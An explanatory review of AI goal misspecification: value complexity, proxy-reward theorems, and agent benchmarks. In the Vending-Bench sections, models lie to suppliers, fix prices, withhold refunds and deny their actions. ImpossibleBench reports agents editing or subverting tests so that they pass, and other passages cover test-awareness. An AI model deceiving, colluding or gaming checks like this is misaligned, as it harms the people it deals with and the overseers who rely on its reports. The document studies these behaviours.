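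How far a learned behaviour spreads also depends on the instruction it was trained under. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models on four behaviours, including mentioning goblins in every answer, under 15 opening instructions. When models learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", the behaviour spread to most other instructions. When they learned it under some other instructions, it stayed largely confined to the training instruction. "Always mention goblins" is shorter than "mention goblins when given this instruction" in every case, so a preference for short rules can't explain the difference. Behaviour spread further when the training instruction put the model in a state close to its default persona. For Qwen3-4B, distance from that persona correlated at 0.72 with how narrowly the behaviour spread.

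*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow training has broad effects.

None of these experiments measured the description length of what the models learned. Their results are consistent with a preference for rules that are short given what the model already represents, but equally consistent with a preference for familiar behaviour. To separate the two, an experimenter could add equally familiar exceptions to a rule one at a time and count how many more examples the model needs each time.

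Designers can also tell the model what they want to stay the same. Zhao and colleagues penalized models during training for drifting away from a reference persona. In reinforcement learning on tasks where models had learned to cheat 42% to 55% of the time, the penalty reduced cheating to at most 0.2% under every instruction they tested, and the models kept their accuracy gains.

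## How much must be specified before a goal is safe to pursue?

Suppose designers succeed in giving the household robot exactly the goal they wrote, "switch on the lamp as soon as possible". A vase stands in the way, and going around it takes two seconds longer than knocking it over. The goal mentions time but not vases, so the best policy under that goal is to knock the vase over. More generally, an agent can sacrifice anything its goal leaves out to get a little more of what the goal mentions.

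Russell (2014) argues in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising an objective that depends on only some of the variables it can change will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of them. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* adds that this is likely when maximising something takes the world to unusual states, but may not happen when the variables only need plausible values. For example, a robot with a whole minute to reach the lamp has no reason to hit the vase, even though its goal doesn't protect the vase.

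The designers could add "and don't break the vase", then similar rules for the laptop and the cat. How long this list must be depends on what people value, what the agent can do and how much it already knows.

### The complexity of value

The *complexity of value* thesis is that a great deal must be specified. According to Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an AI that had to do the right thing without consulting people further would need a goal with a large description length, and any goal short enough to write by hand would lead to unacceptable results.

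The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom, fairness and adventure. Arbital argues against reducing some of these to others, such as treating freedom as only a means to happiness. It says that an agent with little power might increase freedom to increase happiness, but a very powerful one would find something more effective, such as making a huge number of brains and setting each to maximum happiness.

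The thesis follows from three claims, together with the orthogonality thesis:

- **Intrinsic complexity.** Values consist of many independent facts. Someone defining "worthwhile happiness" would have to rule out tiny programs that collect rewards, then a wire in the brain's pleasure centre, then a pleasant simulation full of imaginary friends. None of these corrections follows from the ones before.
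- **Incompressibility.** No short rule generates all these facts.
- **Fragility.** A nearly complete description can be nearly worthless. An agent with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description might achieve none of the value, for example if the missing 50 bytes said that somebody has to be conscious to enjoy it.

The case for incompressibility is the weakest. Arbital relies on the counting argument, but that argument is about strings chosen at random. Jeremy Bentham tried to reduce all value to pleasure, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to reduce it to compressing sensory information. Arbital regards both attempts as failures, which is some evidence that the next attempt will fail, but not proof.

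The thesis also makes an exception for "meta" goals, such as "find out what people want and do that", which refer to people's values instead of listing them. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* quotes another Arbital page, which suggests that such a goal could be much shorter than a description of the values themselves. The page also says that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for such a goal had quickly failed.

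Barnett disputes how much follows from the thesis. He thinks it shows little more than that an AI has to learn human values because programmers can't write them out. Part of the disagreement is over what "human values" means. A model can learn from text how people answer moral questions today. But people might reach different conclusions after much more thought, and good answers to today's questions are weaker evidence about those conclusions.

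### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes when leaving something out of an objective is harmful. The paper describes the state of the world by L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something people want more of. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and because resources are limited, raising one eventually means lowering another. A robot maximizes a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes.

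Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers leave diversity and well-being out of the proxy because they are harder to measure. If all four attributes have a minimum of zero and the system starts with high diversity and well-being, it might develop like this:

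| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 |

Someone who checked on the system partway through would conclude that the proxy was working well.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further and use the resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes.

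The damage in this example is limited because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. A second theorem describes when there is no such limit. For any level of utility, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually take people below it under two conditions:

- People can't keep their utility above any fixed level while some attribute rises or falls without limit. (Formally, the set of feasible states with at least that much utility is compact.)
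- At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

The first condition typically holds when returns diminish. If each extra unit of revenue is worth less than the one before, while each lost unit of well-being matters just as much, the losses eventually outweigh the gains. But if the robot always gives up one unit of well-being for one unit of revenue, and people value the two equally, it can continue forever without making anyone worse off.

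### Mentioning everything

A goal can mention every attribute and still be dangerous. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) took up Neth's criticism that the earlier model, though insightful, is too narrow because it considers only proxies that leave something out. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant and, like its owners, cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If its objective gives too much weight to meals, the agent buys the cheapest ingredients, serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

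A general version of this result has been proved for attributes that cannot grow without limit. In some outcomes, no attribute can improve without another getting worse. If people would hate even one of these outcomes, some proxy rewards every attribute they care about and still leads to it.

Another example is a railway junction with two switches, which allow four settings. People rate the settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. If a proxy matches the first three ratings but gives the crash a 1, an agent that maximizes the proxy will cause a crash. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and a wrong rating for just one of them could lead to a crash.

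Maximizing a proxy for utility can cause a large loss only if the proxy is far off in some state. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 100 and the proxy is never off by more than 1. Then the state with the highest proxy score has a utility at most 2 points below the best possible. This limit depends on the worst error rather than the average, so tests on a sample of states can show that the average error is small while missing the worst one.

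Cross and colleagues proved that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability for each proxy. They consider a bias toward simple functions a natural assumption, but which functions count as simple depends on the choice of universal machine. Such a bias might make catastrophic proxies less likely, since "rate the settings as people do, except for the crash" is probably longer than the same rule without the exception.

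### A minimum number of bits

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) quantify how much a proxy reward function must contain. In their model, the designer's true reward function, r*, scores every possible outcome between −1 and 1. An outcome can be a whole course of events, such as everything a software agent observes while it works for a company. The designer can't write out r* exactly, so they give the agent a proxy, r̂. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

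Both reward functions are *consequentialist*, meaning they score outcomes and not the actions that led to them. The model does not cover an agent that only imitates human actions.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as an expected true reward below a safety threshold, which they place somewhere between the expected true rewards of two hypothetical agents. The first agent chooses its policy knowing nothing about its environment or what people want. A humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network, for instance, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second agent knows its environment perfectly and skilfully maximises a reward function that has nothing to do with what people want. It could rearrange the world into something unrecognisable, and Marklund and colleagues assume that it does much worse than the first.

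The threshold can be as high as the harmless robot's result, so a "catastrophe" in this sense can be fairly mild. But the intended cases are serious. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down to protect itself when a sensor reading gets too high. The agent raises the limits to reduce shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. This leaves the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

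The designer has to write the proxy before knowing what the agent will be able to do. The *attainability* of an outcome is the chance that an agent who knows its environment could bring it about if it tried, averaged over all the environments it might be in. "The lamp is on at noon" may have an attainability of 99%. An exact sequence of every event at an electricity company over a year has an attainability close to zero.

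Their first theorem gives the minimum amount of information that a safe proxy contains about the true reward:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 / highest attainability) × KL( Bern(threshold) ‖ Bern(baseline) ).

The left-hand side is the mutual information, the number of bits that the proxy conveys about what people want. A message of k bits can convey at most k. The baseline is the average true reward from skilfully pursuing an unrelated goal, plus half its standard deviation. Bern(a) stands for a coin that lands heads with probability a, and KL measures how different two such coins are:

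KL( Bern(a) ‖ Bern(b) ) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.001, this is 0.5 × log₂(500) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999), or about 4 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, the proxy has to convey at least 4 million bits.

A simple case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose one in 1,000 outcomes is safe, with a reward of 1, and the rest are unsafe, with a reward of 0. Picking an outcome that is certain to be safe takes about 10 bits, since log₂(1,000) ≈ 10. Picking one that is safe half the time takes only about 4. Now suppose the outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, and the agent will be able to reach the outcomes in just one of them. The designer doesn't know which group, so the proxy must rank a good outcome highest in every group, which takes about 4 bits per group.

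Changing the numbers shows which of them matter most:

| Threshold | Baseline | Highest attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | Certain | 4 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in a million | 4 million bits |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in a billion | 4 billion bits |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 in a million | 740,000 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 14 million bits |
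| 0.99 | 0.001 | 1 in a million | 9.8 million bits |

Dividing the baseline by a million multiplies the requirement by only about 3.5, while dividing the attainability by a thousand multiplies the requirement by a thousand.

People could feasibly supply four million bits. Choosing the better of two outcomes conveys at most one bit. Someone who made one comparison a minute for 2,000 hours a year would supply up to 120,000 bits, so about 33 people could supply four million in a year. At an attainability of one in a billion, supplying enough bits would take 33,000 people working for a year, and at one in a trillion it would take 33 million.

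A one-line goal is far too short on its own. With the same threshold and baseline, the 200 bits of "maximise the bank balance" could be enough only if some outcome had an attainability of at least 1 in 50. Even a message long enough to satisfy the theorem may not be safe, because its bits may describe the wrong outcomes.

### Limiting the agent

The theorem applies to an agent that finds the very best policy for its proxy. Marklund and colleagues also considered an agent that prefers policies with high proxy scores but stays close to a harmless starting mixture of policies. It chooses policy π with probability proportional to

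P₀(π) × e^(λ f(π)),

where P₀ is the starting mixture, f(π) is the policy's expected proxy reward and λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the proxy. As λ grows, it concentrates on the policies with the highest scores.

Suppose about half the policies in the starting mixture are mediocre and the rest are good, except for one in a million that is disastrous but wrongly gets the highest score from the proxy.

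| Policy | Share at the start | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | About half | 0.4 | 0 |
| Good | About half | 0.8 | 1 |
| Disastrous | 1 in a million | 0 | 3 |

The average true reward first rises and then collapses:

| Optimisation pressure λ | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.04 |

Marklund and colleagues call this pattern Goldilocks' Law. They proved that however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy within that limit, pursued with some level of pressure above zero, does better than the harmless starting point. The proof requires only that the policies in the starting mixture sometimes differ in how good they really are.

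The proof uses a proxy made of a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus a lot of random noise. At very low optimization pressure, the noise averages out across good and bad policies, while the scaled-down reward always favours the good ones. At high pressure, the agent chooses the policy that happens to have the highest noise value.

This offers only limited reassurance, because the improvement can be tiny and the theorem doesn't establish how much optimisation pressure is too much. In the example, the reward is close to its peak at λ = 4 and almost gone at λ = 8. Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a language model close to its pretrained version or stopping training early, but an agent limited this way may miss valuable outcomes that people couldn't have found themselves.

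### Are outcomes really independent?

The figure of 4 million bits depends on a strong assumption that each outcome's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Under this assumption, knowing that a blackout in March is bad would not help predict whether a blackout in April is bad.

Yudkowsky, in a passage that Barnett quotes, points out that a finite message could describe all the judgements a person would make. Suppose that message took up a gigabyte, which is 8 billion bits. Sending it would convey the person's values perfectly, so no proxy could need more. Yet with the same threshold and baseline, the theorem requires more than 8 billion bits whenever the highest attainability is below about one in 2 billion. It can require more only because it assumes an endless supply of outcomes, with no rule connecting one outcome's value to another's. Rewards like these, unlike human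 values, have no finite description.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and partly relax the assumption in a second theorem. They group outcomes that have the same reward, so an agent that learns about one blackout also learns about all similar blackouts. Rewards still have to be independent between groups. The formula is the same, except that it uses the highest attainability of any group. When actions have predictable results, a group's attainability is the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in it.

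How much generalisation helps depends on whether similar outcomes are possible in the same environments. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with an attainability of one in a million. If they are all possible or all impossible together, the group's attainability is still one in a million, and the proxy still needs at least 4 million bits. Marklund and colleagues consider this case and conclude that generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem. But if each outcome is possible or impossible independently of the others, the chance that at least one is possible is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%, and the proxy needs at least about 6 bits.

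Many real goals are probably somewhere in between. A power grid can get through a year without a blackout in many ways, and an obstacle to one often leaves others open. But some obstacles, such as a national fuel shortage, could rule out nearly all of them.

Marklund and colleagues' estimate for the coding agent is also hard to justify. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But a terabyte is the size of the full record, and the theorem concerns only the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. In the simple case with a threshold of 0.5, picking one out would take a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2^(16 trillion) were safe.

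### What pretraining supplies

Information about what people want counts in the theorem wherever it comes from, so designers don't have to supply all of it. Suppose a language model learns from 10 trillion words of text. At six bytes a word, that is about 5 × 10^14 bits. If even one bit in 100 million conveyed something new about what people want, the text would supply more than 4 million bits of that information. A short instruction that points to this knowledge could then produce a proxy containing far more information than the instruction.

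That would meet the minimum if the information ended up in the agent's objective, not just in its knowledge, and if it covered the outcomes the agent can bring about. Human text is mostly about situations people have experienced or imagined, while a very capable agent might find strategies that nobody has thought of.

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, uses a different model to show how much shared prior beliefs can reduce the communication needed. A person and an AI exchange messages until they agree, to within ε and with probability at least 1 − δ, on the value of a task. Scott Aaronson showed earlier that if they start with the same priors, a number of messages proportional to 1/(δε²) is enough, however many states the task has. With ε and δ both 0.1, that is 1,000 times a constant. If their priors differ, Nayebi's upper bound also grows in proportion to the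 number of states, and 50 true-or-false facts give about 10^15 states.

Training on human text might bring an AI's beliefs closer to people's, but Nayebi considers identical priors unrealistic even for two people.

### Updating the objective

The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes the same weakness in models trained on human preferences. A trained reward model is a fixed record of what people valued in the examples. The language model then finds outputs unlike those examples, and the reward model can't adjust until developers retrain it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes part of the problem to "objective compression", the loss of information when training reduces complex human values to something as small as a single score.

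Marklund and colleagues propose that agents keep learning people's preferences while working. The designer could give feedback on what the agent does, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or infer what the designer wants from its surroundings.

In the simple case with a million groups of outcomes, the designer needed 4 million bits because any of the groups might have been the reachable one. If the agent first finds out which group it can reach and then asks, the designer needs to supply only about 4. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such updating would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. At the least, the agent would have to ask before doing anything irreversible, and the designer would have to understand the options well enough to answer.

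Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that updating works in their model if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with the updates and doesn't interfere with the human's ability to make them. At regular intervals, the human gives the robot a new proxy containing the attributes that would add the most utility for the resources they use. For the recommendation system, those are revenue and engagement at the start. Once all four attributes reach 5, extra resources would add the same utility to any of them, so the human tells the robot to stop. Utility then stays at 20 instead of falling to 14.14.

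Goals are hard to learn from people's choices because choices reflect means as well as ends. Someone who always takes the better-paid job may want the money only for what it buys. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a simple example, that a standard method of learning rewards from choices confuses the two and that even slight confusion can cause severe misalignment. Asking the person about more jobs won't correct this if the system misinterprets every answer in the same way.

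## What do AI agents disturb when told to pursue one short goal?

Since 2025 the San Francisco startup Andon Labs has put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine and told each one to make as much money as it can. By September 2026 the company's leaderboard listed 63 models. The goal has hardly changed, so this is close to an experiment that keeps a one-line goal fixed and varies the agent.

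### One machine, one year

In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year. It looks for wholesalers online, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers write to ask for refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the bank balance at the end.

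*Vending-Bench Arena* adds competition by having several agents run vending machines at the same location. The agents can email and trade with one another, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. An agent can deceive suppliers or ignore customers in either version, but it can fix prices with rivals only in the Arena. Balances from the two versions aren't comparable, because agents in the Arena compete for the same customers.

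The bank balance doesn't measure what happens to a supplier who cuts a price because of a false quote, a customer who never gets a refund, or a rival who trusts an agreement. These are the goal's side effects within the simulated world.

### Losing the thread in 2025

Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) introduced the original version to measure long-term coherence, the ability to keep working sensibly on a long task. Every job in the business is easy, so an agent that fails has probably lost track of what it is doing.

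Some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot what they had ordered, or became fixated on something irrelevant, and they seldom recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided the business had closed and tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's working memory filled up, so a lack of memory probably wasn't the cause.

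These agents mostly harmed their own businesses. The agents of 2026 were much better at making money, and some made it at other people's expense.

### Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in the single-agent version of Vending-Bench. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives its average final balance as $8,017.59, compared with $5,478.16 for Gemini 3, the previous record holder. Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers to get lower prices. It also avoided paying refunds and, according to a news report that Radio Royal carried, praised itself for saving hundreds of dollars this way.

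In the Arena, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. When a rival machine ran short of KitKats, Opus 4.6 raised its own KitKat price by 75%. It also deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and, Futurism reported, several simulated months later denied doing so.

Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in May, behaved better than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no instances of the deception or power-seeking seen in those models. Opus 4.8 still took part in price-fixing, but less often than they had. It also earned much less than other recent Claude models.

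Most of Opus 4.8's losses had causes other than its honesty. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, often left the machine mostly empty, and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. It did better with a lower reasoning setting. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's memory faster, so the software had to condense its history more often and lost more information.

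Its reasons for behaving well were also less reassuring than the behaviour. On one occasion, it declined to raise prices with a competitor because this was risky and "probably against the rules". An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had turned down collusion, saying that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. An agent that holds back only because it fears a penalty may stop holding back once it learns there is no penalty.

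Claude Fable 5 partly returned to the old behaviour in June. It falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 proposed every price-fixing agreement. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

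Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also gives results from the company's other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude, but attempts to coordinate prices also made up more than twice as large a share of its emails.

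Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing it under the name of "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. The company speculates that Fable 5 may avoid the misconduct that is easiest to detect rather than the most harmful, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

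Even so, Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 in the single-agent version and finished behind both rivals in the Arena.

### Opus 5 and the two-dollar water

Claude Opus 5 set a single-agent record in July, with an average of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes that figure to the competitive version, the Arena, but Andon Labs lists it on the single-agent leaderboard. Opus 5 came second in the Arena. TechFeed's summary of a RuntimeWire article gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

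The agents knew that their competitors were AI models, but each used a human name, so none knew which model it was dealing with. They could write to "management", which sent the same reply to every complaint and never intervened.

An account of one episode appears in a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, Сизов (2026), *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle:

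1. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and the others agreed.
2. It then cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.
3. Opus 5 accused it of manipulation but said it wouldn't report this to management, because undercutting was competition and not fraud.
4. Opus 5 lowered its own price to $2.14.
5. GPT-5.6 Sol complained to management and demanded that Opus 5 be fined or disqualified.

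Over all the games, however, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. These counts partly reflect how many agreements each agent made, and Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games. At one point, it noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later proposed setting price floors and dividing up the products.

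Refunds are easier to compare, because an agent can pay them without a rival's cooperation. Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 over six games. In one game, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and effort because there was no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. If its total also covers six games, it paid about $109 a game, or roughly 1.5% of its final balance.

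### Later runs

Andon Labs tested three more models in September and reported the results in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's working memory at the time or the model's reasoning showed that it made the number up on purpose. Models often misremember prices, so without this rule the count would include honest mistakes.

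All three lied to suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda and had asked for a price of $1.00 but been refused. It told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. In another run, the model cut the prices it had paid by about 21% and presented the results as its previous distributor's price list.

The table combines these results with the earlier ones. The balances are averages from the single-agent version.

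| Model | Balance | Lies to suppliers | Price-fixing in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | None found | Refused every proposal |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Below Opus 4.7's $10,937 | None found | Yes, but less than earlier Claude models |
| Claude Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7's $10,937 | Yes | Proposed every agreement in five games |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | Yes, in all six games |
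| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | None found | Proposed a price floor, then undercut it |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None found | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | Considered it about 30 times and always refused |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | No |

The models also differed in ways the table doesn't show. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and it refused most refunds.

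By mid-November a Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, led the single-agent version with $16,484, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

### One sentence, many side effects

Agents with the same goal had different side effects. One agent invented price lists while another never lied, and one paid customers $8.54 while another paid them $655. So neither the length of the goal's description nor its exact wording can determine what else an agent will disturb.

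The instruction to maximise the balance doesn't settle which methods an agent will use, because an agent can make a lot of money in many different ways. GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned the second-highest balance on record, while Fable 5 lied and colluded but did poorly. Bargaining well, keeping the machine full and paying steady attention all year seem to matter far more than dishonesty. An agent's choice of methods therefore has to come from its training. In terms of conditional description length, every model receives the same short message, but each combines it with different background knowledge and habits.

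Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on incomplete objectives, whatever the proxy leaves out should end up at its minimum. Opus 5's refunds came close to that, but GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't. The theorem describes a perfect optimiser, while a language model is far from one and may keep paying refunds out of habit. A model that optimised harder might stop, particularly if it noticed, as Opus 5 did, that nobody penalised it for not paying.

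The comparison rests on only five or six single-agent runs and a handful of Arena games per model. A year's run produces tens of millions of tokens (pieces of words), so Andon Labs may have missed some misconduct. The models also met different rivals in the Arena, and a model that never proposes a cartel will join one only if a rival proposes it. But lies to suppliers don't depend on the rivals, and the difference in refunds arose between agents in the same games.

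The variation also doesn't mean that words make no difference. A different instruction might make all of these models behave better, or worse.

### Does the prompt invite ruthlessness?

Many people would say that Opus 4.6 did what Andon Labs asked. Claude World reports that the instruction was to do "whatever it takes" to maximise the balance, and a person told this at the start of a board game would feel free to bluff. The system prompt on Andon Labs' own page opens more plainly, with a primary goal "to maximize profits and your bank account balance over the course of one year", but it adds that only the balance counts.

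The objection has some force, because the prompt names one measure of success and rules out no methods, and management's silence suggests that any method is allowed. Running the same model with and without "whatever it takes" would show how much the phrase contributes. But the objection can't explain the differences between models. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 were both told to maximise the balance, and only one of them treated that goal as permission to invent quotes. The misbehaving agents also didn't always think they had permission, since Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical before proposing it.

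Employers also tell people to maximise profits and expect them to obey the law without being told. An agent that needed every such limit in writing would be hard to use, because its instructions would have to anticipate every dishonest method it might think of.

Two other benchmarks test agents without inviting them to be ruthless. In *BioBlue*, which Pihlakas and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in 2026, some of the goals explicitly tell a language model *not* to maximise. The environments are very simple. On each turn, the model sees a few numbers and decides how much of something to consume or collect. The tasks come from biology and economics:

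- **One target.** Keep a quantity near a set level, as a body does with its temperature, where too much is as bad as too little.
- **Several targets.** Keep more than one quantity near its level at the same time.
- **A renewable resource.** Harvest it without taking so much that it can't grow back.
- **Diminishing returns.** Collect several goods, each of which is worth less the more of it the agent already has.

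The last task rewards balance, even though collecting more of any good always raises the score. If each of two goods is worth the square root of the amount collected, an agent that collects 50 units of each scores about 14.1, while one that collects 100 units of a single good scores 10.

Models often began well, which suggests that they understood the instructions. After several good decisions, some began to maximise one quantity, ignoring its target or neglecting the other quantities, and they usually didn't recover. Pihlakas and colleagues argue that these errors differ from ordinary confusion because they resembled the behaviour of an agent with a single unbounded goal, whereas a confused agent would make errors in all directions. Other runs went well to the end, so the same model could succeed or fail with the same instructions.

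The cause is unclear. One possibility is that a model tends to continue any pattern in its own earlier answers, so a few slightly larger harvests in a row lead to still larger ones. The environments are far simpler than a real job, and a model given only numbers for many turns may act differently in a richer setting. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a bounded goal is enough to make an agent safe, because the agent may not stick to it.

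*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives coding agents tasks that they can't complete honestly. The researchers took programming problems from existing benchmarks and changed the automatic tests to contradict the written description. For example, the description might specify a function that adds two numbers, while a test passes only if 2 + 2 gives 5. No program can follow the description and pass that test, so the share of tasks an agent passes is its cheating rate.

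On one set of altered software problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time. Agents sometimes used simple methods, such as editing the test or adding a special case for the one input it checked. They also used more elaborate ones, such as redefining "equal" so that the comparison always came out true.

This test is harsher than the vending machine in one respect, because an agent can run the machine profitably without cheating, while here an honest agent must fail. The benchmark therefore measures what an agent does when the stated goal conflicts with what the user evidently wants, not how often it would cheat on ordinary work. The goal "Make the tests pass" is short and easy to check, but an agent can meet it by damaging the tests, which exist only to show whether the program works.

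### Does it matter that nobody was hurt?

Vending-Bench is a simulation, so no real customer lost money, and the agents' reasoning often reflected this. Fable 5's reasoning justified skipping a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". People who bluff in poker can still be honest at work, and similarly, an agent that lies to a simulated supplier may not lie to a real one.

An agent that suspects it is being tested can behave worse or more carefully. Fable 5 used its suspicions as an excuse for misconduct, while Opus 4.8 sometimes wondered what punishment the designers had programmed in and became more careful. The later Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark and remembered details of its design from the published paper. 新智元 reports that it suspected suppliers' bankruptcies and customers' complaints were traps, and that it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.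 It came twelfth with $9,628, though Andon Labs thinks its caution explains only part of that result.

The same problem arises in tests that don't involve vending machines. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit, the model's internal activity suggested that it regarded the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can work out from a simulated year how the agent would treat real customers.

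Real shops provide some evidence. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with instructions to generate profits. Its main fault was leniency. Staff talked it into giving discounts, and it sold some goods for less than they cost. Andon Labs later installed machines in other offices, where AI agents decided what to stock and how much to charge. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven machines. Sonnet 3.7 is older and weaker than Opus 5, so the *Project Vend* result can't show how Opus 5 would run the same shop.

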